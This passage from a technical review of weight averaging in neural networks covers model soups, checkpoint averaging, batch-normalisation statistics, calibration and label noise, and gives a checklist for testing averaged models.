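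They also tested pairs of models from their hyperparameter search. At low learning rates, soups and ensembles were about equally accurate, but neither did very well. At moderate rates, both did well. At high rates, both did worse, and soups were less accurate than ensembles. Raising the learning rate thus creates useful diversity up to a point, after which it moves the models too far apart to average well and makes each one less accurate.

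The worst failures were in text classification, where Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned each of five language models 32 times on each of four tasks. The table gives the scores for T5-large, the largest T5 model they tested.

| Task | Best single model | Uniform soup | Greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 93.4 | 74.8 | 93.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 82.7 | 50.2 | 84.8 |
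| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 61.7 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (SST-2) | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.3 |

The CoLA score is a correlation, so a score of zero means the soup's answers were unrelated to the correct ones. The uniform soup was worse than the best single model in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and tied with it in the other.

The range of learning rates is a likely cause. In the text experiments, the rates went up to 0.001, and about a third of the runs used a rate above 0.0001. The search that produced the 72 CLIP models stopped at 0.0001, and their uniform soup was only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the best single model. The text and CLIP experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

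The greedy soup never did worse than the best single model on these tasks and did better in half of the 20 cases. However, these are validation scores. If the researchers also used the validation sets to choose which models to average, as seems likely, the greedy soup could not have scored below the best single model. Some of the gains are also tiny. On RTE, BERT-base improved by 0.7 points, which is two of the 277 validation examples.

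Greedy selection often rejects most of the candidates. It kept 5 of the 72 CLIP models and 14 of 58 models based on ViT-G, a much larger image network. A barrier is only one possible reason for a rejection, since a model connected to the soup can still lower the soup's accuracy slightly. In the ViT-G search, however, models trained with one version of sharpness-aware minimisation were clearly incompatible with the soup, and adding them caused a large drop in accuracy. The final soup did include a model trained with another version.

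Greedy selection can also produce a soup that beats the best single model when a uniform soup does not. With 32 fine-tuned ResNet-101s on CIFAR-100, *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU* reports an accuracy of 87.10% for the best single model, 86.47% for the uniform soup, 88.62% for the greedy soup and 89.61% for an ensemble.

### When there is no barrier but also no gain

In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) show that averaging models may not improve accuracy even when there is no significant drop in accuracy along the lines between them. This was the case for ResNet-50s they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 from the same pre-trained weights, where the averaged models were no more accurate than a single one.

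This seems to conflict with the CLIP experiments, in which averaging runs with different seeds did help. The final layer may explain the difference, because Sadrtdinov and colleagues randomly initialised a separate one for each network, whereas Wortsman and colleagues usually started all their runs from one fitted in advance. CLIP's pre-training may also matter, since Wortsman and colleagues found that CLIP models gained more from souping than models pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

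Sadrtdinov and colleagues then looked for a better way to explore the region around the pre-trained weights. They fine-tuned a network, raised the learning rate, lowered it again, saved the result and repeated the cycle. The outcome depended on how far each cycle moved the weights:

- Short cycles or low learning rates gave nearly identical networks, and averaging them helped only slightly.
- Moderate settings gave networks that differed but were still connected, and their average was clearly better than a single network.
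- Long cycles at high rates moved the networks out of the region. Accuracy dropped along the lines between them, and their soups failed.

Moving further away also made the individual networks worse. Their test accuracy fell with each cycle even though training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum, which suggests they were overfitting and losing the benefits of pre-training.

The same paper's method, StarSSE, avoids this drift by starting every later network from the first fine-tuned one, so the networks spread out around a common centre. On CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pre-training, a StarSSE soup was about as accurate as an ensemble of the same networks. StarSSE soups also beat soups of ordinary fine-tuned models in a larger test with CLIP on ImageNet.

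In all known cases where models can be averaged successfully, they share a starting model. Fuller and colleagues extended these cases to models trained with different objectives. They took an image model and trained four copies without labels, each with a different algorithm. One algorithm, for example, trains the model to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture, and another trains it to recognise two distorted versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned each copy on ImageNet with labels.

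They tested 64 mixtures of the four models, not just the equal average, on eight test sets. The best model was always a mixture, and the worst was always one of the four original models. Models trained in very different ways can therefore still mix well, provided their weights stay close enough. The extra training lasted only five epochs at a low learning rate, so the result may not hold for longer training.

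### What averaging adds after a full learning-rate decay

Averaging along one run rarely fails this badly, because neighbouring checkpoints are close together. A more common problem is that it helps very little. Ajroldi and colleagues tested it on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification, using optimiser settings that other researchers had tuned heavily. They compared an EMA with LAWA, which averages the most recent checkpoints with equal weights.

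With both methods, training reached a target score in 78% of the usual number of steps on average. Reaching the targets on all the tasks took an estimated 540 GPU-hours with an EMA, compared with 636 without averaging. The best averaging window covered about 1% of the training run.

Averaging hardly changed the final scores when training continued to the end and the learning rate fell to zero. It lowered the loss on an ad-click prediction task from 0.1237 to 0.1235, though translation improved more noticeably. In a speech-recognition experiment, averaging helped a lot when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only a little, but hardly helped when the rate fell to zero.

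However, even carefully tuned averaging at a constant learning rate did worse than ordinary learning rate decay on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied widely between runs.

Ajroldi and colleagues also found that an average taken partway through a long run performs about as well as a shorter run with a complete learning-rate decay. A shorter run might therefore have produced much of the calibration gain that EMAs showed on clean labels. This result should not be applied to noisy labels, where the decay leads to memorisation.

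### Outdated batch-normalisation statistics

Some averaged models fail only because their batch-normalisation statistics are out of date. Morales-Brotons and colleagues compared five exponential moving averages (EMAs) of the weights from the same ResNet-18 run, with decay factors from 0.968 to 0.998. A high decay factor, which gives the EMA a longer memory, ruined the network when it used running averages of the old statistics, but helped when the statistics were recomputed.

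Such a small mismatch can ruin a network. Suppose a unit's signal has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two models, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Averaging the weights that produce the signal reduces its variance to (1 + 1 + 2·0.5)/4 = 0.75 and its standard deviation to 0.87. The batch-normalisation layer still divides by the stored standard deviation of 1, so the signal stays too small.

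The next layer receives this weaker signal and shrinks it again. After 17 such layers in a simple network, only about 9% of the original strength would be left. Real networks have shortcut connections and added constants that complicate this calculation, but the errors can build up in a similar way.

Recomputing the statistics needs no labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it. It takes one pass over the data, which is little compute if done once after training but a lot if the average has to be ready at every step, for example because it is used as a teacher. The usual compromise then is a shorter averaging window.

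Networks without batch normalisation, which include most transformers, do not need this step.

### Checking an average before using it

These failures suggest a check that takes little time compared with training:

1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training the models or choosing the ingredients. The labels should be clean if possible.
2. Mix the two models at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.
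3. If the network uses batch normalisation, recompute the statistics separately for every mixture.
4. Measure accuracy and cross-entropy at each point, then fit a temperature to each mixture on other held-out examples and measure cross-entropy again.
5. Compare each mixture with the better of the two models as well as with the straight line between their scores.

The last step matters because averaging models that are poor or very unequal can give a bad model even when there is no barrier on the line between them, as *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out.

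The midpoint is the most important point to test for an equal average, but unequal mixtures can be better. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 wide ResNet-20s from different random weights, matched the units of each pair and mixed their weights. At λ = 0.1, the mixture was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the nearer model. Accuracy then fell towards the midpoint. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no such gain. The approximation for excess loss helps explain why unequal mixtures are safer. For the same curvature, the excess at λ = 0.1 is 36% of the excess at the midpoint.

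A gain of 0.18 percentage points is 18 images in a test set of 10,000, which is too small to detect reliably with a single pair of models. The gain justifies testing several values of λ but doesn't justify preferring λ = 0.1.

Measuring only loss or only accuracy can be misleading. Hepburn and colleagues found pairs of models with loss barriers they considered small (between 0.1 and 1) where accuracy still fell by up to 15%. Some mixtures had lower loss than the original models but also lower accuracy.

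Averaging can lower both cross-entropy and accuracy when the original models are overconfident. Suppose there are two classes, and both models are right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.99. Their cross-entropy is 0.47. If their average is right only 85% of the time but has a confidence of 0.85, its cross-entropy is 0.42. Fitting a temperature to the original models would reduce their confidence to 0.90 and their cross-entropy to 0.33, which shows that the average has lost useful information.

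If an average fails even with recomputed statistics, a bug in the code may be the cause. Wortsman and colleagues warn that many language models use the same matrix for their input and output layers, so a program that averages weights in place can modify that matrix twice. Averaging one layer at a time, as *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* does, can also help locate where the failure begins.

With more than two ingredients, the check should include the full average. The lines between pairs don't pass through it, and because transitivity is only moderate, the full average can perform badly even when every pair averages well.

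### Calibration and label noise along the line

If accuracy on clean test data collapses at the midpoint, the equal average is useless even if it is well calibrated. A flat accuracy curve is much less informative, because confidence can change while accuracy stays the same.

Mixtures of the pre-trained and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had no accuracy barrier on reasoning tasks, but their ECE rose steadily with λ.

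Kiss and colleagues found a related effect in image networks. Near either end of the line between two models, the mixture's logits were almost exactly a constant multiple of the nearer model's logits. Temperature scaling may therefore be able to produce most of the change in calibration near the ends without a second model.

A method that combines mixed weights with averaged outputs also reportedly achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and calibration. However, this method is partly an ensemble, so the result does not show that mixed weights alone are better calibrated.

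Results on corrupted images are also weak evidence about label noise. Ghyselincks and colleagues found that soups that gained more on ordinary images also gained more on corrupted ones, and the soups of Fuller and colleagues improved most on corrupted images. But the corruption, such as blur or noise, was in the test images, and the training labels were correct.

Two models that have memorised the same wrong labels can be perfectly connected, and their average may have memorised those labels too. Hepburn and colleagues found that models from the same low-loss region tend to share more mistakes than models from different regions. The closeness that makes averaging possible may therefore also limit how many memorised errors averaging can remove.

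With noisy labels, a barrier on the training set can be a good sign. Suppose 40% of the training labels are wrong and two models have memorised all of them, so both reach 100% training accuracy. If their average still fits every correct label but only three quarters of the wrong ones, its training accuracy is 90%. This looks like a barrier of ten percentage points, although the average fits fewer wrong labels than either model. Anyone who checks for barriers on the noisy training data could therefore reject the average because it memorised less, which is the property they wanted.
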